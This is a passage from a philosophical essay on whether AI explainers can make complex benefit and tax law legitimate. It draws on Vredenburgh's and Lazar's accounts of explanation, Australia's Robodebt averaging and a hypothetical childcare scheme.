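The family also has to decide what to argue. An explainer that aims to win will argue that the payment did not count as earnings. The parent might also want to argue that the limit is unfair to people who get their holiday pay in a lump sum, which might not help the appeal but could get the rule changed. A parent who doesn't understand the dispute may never think of that argument. Clients of human lawyers have the same difficulty, so an explainer can meet much of Vredenburgh's demand if it sets out the choices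 and lets the family decide.

Vredenburgh also values experts because they see many cases and can notice unfair patterns. If the office makes the holiday mistake with one family in 50, an adviser with 1,000 clients will see it about 20 times. An explainer that seals off every conversation will see it in 20 separate conversations and may treat each as an isolated slip. Strict confidentiality, which families need for planning, makes systematic mistakes harder to find. If its users agreed, a provider could count disputes by type without revealing who raised them.

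Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how one public explanation can help many people correct mistakes. An automated system spread people's yearly income evenly over the year and demanded that they repay benefits for fortnights in which this average made their income look too high. Suppose a seasonal worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and nothing for the other 13, during which she receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. The system treats her as earning $1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit stops at an income of $800 a fortnight, the system demands $6,500 that she was entitled to keep. Vredenburgh reports that once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing how the office had handled their own case. If a different combination of factors had produced each debt, the campaigners would have had no single method to publicise.

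### Judging a law that each person sees only in part

A family that wins its appeal may still not know whether the office is treating people properly. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that good results are not enough to justify power. Those who govern must also follow proper procedures and have the right to govern. Under his publicity requirement, reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether both conditions hold.

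Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to choose 100 litter constables at random, tells only the people chosen and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter that you didn't drop. You can't check the constable's claim to authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority.

Lazar thinks that governments owe explanations primarily to the whole political community, because citizens authorise those who govern them. A person who received the right decision may have no complaint, but everyone else can still object if officials reached it improperly. In his view, governments must be able to explain how they make decisions in terms that a reasonably competent citizen can follow, but they need not explain every decision to each citizen in a way fitted to that person's abilities. AI explainers are best at these individual explanations,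 which Lazar does not require.

Complex law can meet his standard more easily than it can meet Yudkowsky's limit of a month's reading. Citizens need not understand every detail, as long as they can find out which rules officials apply, what evidence officials use, whether they treat like cases alike and who authorised them. Where secrecy is necessary, citizens' elected representatives can receive the explanation instead.

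But any number of correct private explanations can fail to meet it. Suppose 1,000 families in the north of a city and 1,000 in the south apply for subsidised childcare, and the office refuses 200 in the north and 500 in the south. Each refused family gets a true explanation of which condition it failed, such as regular working hours. Only someone who counts the refusals will see that the regular-hours requirement mostly excludes shift workers from the warehouses in the south. For everyone else, the scheme is like the black box that Zelenak saw in tax software, except that each family knows the reason for its own result.

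### What explainers could add to public debate

A defender can reply that an explainer with access to the office's records could tell any voter how many families each condition excludes and where they live. Few voters can find this out today, even about fairly simple schemes.

An explainer could also compare one person's treatment with another's. Lazar suggests testing whether officials treat like cases alike by changing a fact that shouldn't matter, such as race, and seeing whether the decision changes. He warns that this can miss discrimination when other facts stand in for race. The test would have the same problem in the city's childcare scheme. If an explainer reran a southern family's application with a northern address, the office would still refuse it, because the rule is about working hours, not addresses. The family would also need the figures for the whole city.

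Explainers could help citizens deliberate by giving them the best arguments on each side and showing, for example, a retired taxpayer what a rule means for a warehouse worker. But deliberation goes badly if everyone arrives with a different account of the law. American agencies partly solve this problem by publishing a notice before they adopt a rule, with the proposal and the reasons for it, so that everyone can comment on the same text. Vredenburgh notes that when the Federal Communications Commission consulted the public in 2017 on repealing its net neutrality rules, many people could not have given a meaningful answer if it had asked only whether internet providers should treat all data equally. An explainer could interpret an agency's notice for each reader, and people who disagreed could go back to the original. If no human could understand the original, they could only compare their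 explainers' versions.

The defender's other good reply is that simple rules can hide unfairness too. Robodebt's averaging takes one sentence to explain, yet Lazar notes that its errors fell disproportionately on those least able to afford them. A flat fine also sounds fair, even though it is harder on poor drivers. Still, because the averaging was simple, anyone with irregular pay who knew about it could easily see and explain what was wrong with it.

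### What remains disputed

Some philosophers deny that institutions generally owe people explanations. *No right to an explanation*, a reply to proposals for such a right, argues that in most cases people have no right to an explanation, either of a particular bureaucratic decision or for the purpose of public justification.

Others think that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high, since most patients would choose a treatment that works better even if nobody knew why. Lazar answers that patients can accept an unexplained treatment because trials have tested it, doctors have earned some trust, and doctors and patients want the same thing. Regulators could try to create similar conditions for explainers by publishing test results and imposing duties of loyalty. But tests can show only whether an explainer correctly predicts the office's decisions, and people would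 still disagree about whether those decisions were fair.

It is also unclear who has to understand the law. Lazar allows representatives to receive some explanations on the public's behalf, and a defender of AI explainers could extend this to legislators, judges and journalists who use explainers to examine the whole system. This works if those people can understand what they find. If the rules are too complex for any human to understand, the representatives will have to trust the explainer too, and voters will be trusting people who know little more than voters do.

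Lazar compares a community that relies on opaque systems to a person who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to do well. He thinks this person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. A defender of AI explainers can object that a well-tested explainer succeeds because it is reliable, whereas the person with the horoscope was only lucky. Hardwig's defence of deference supports this objection, since he requires only good reasons to trust the expert. Lazar wants citizens to have some access to the reasons for decisions, so that they can endorse or reject what officials do in their name.
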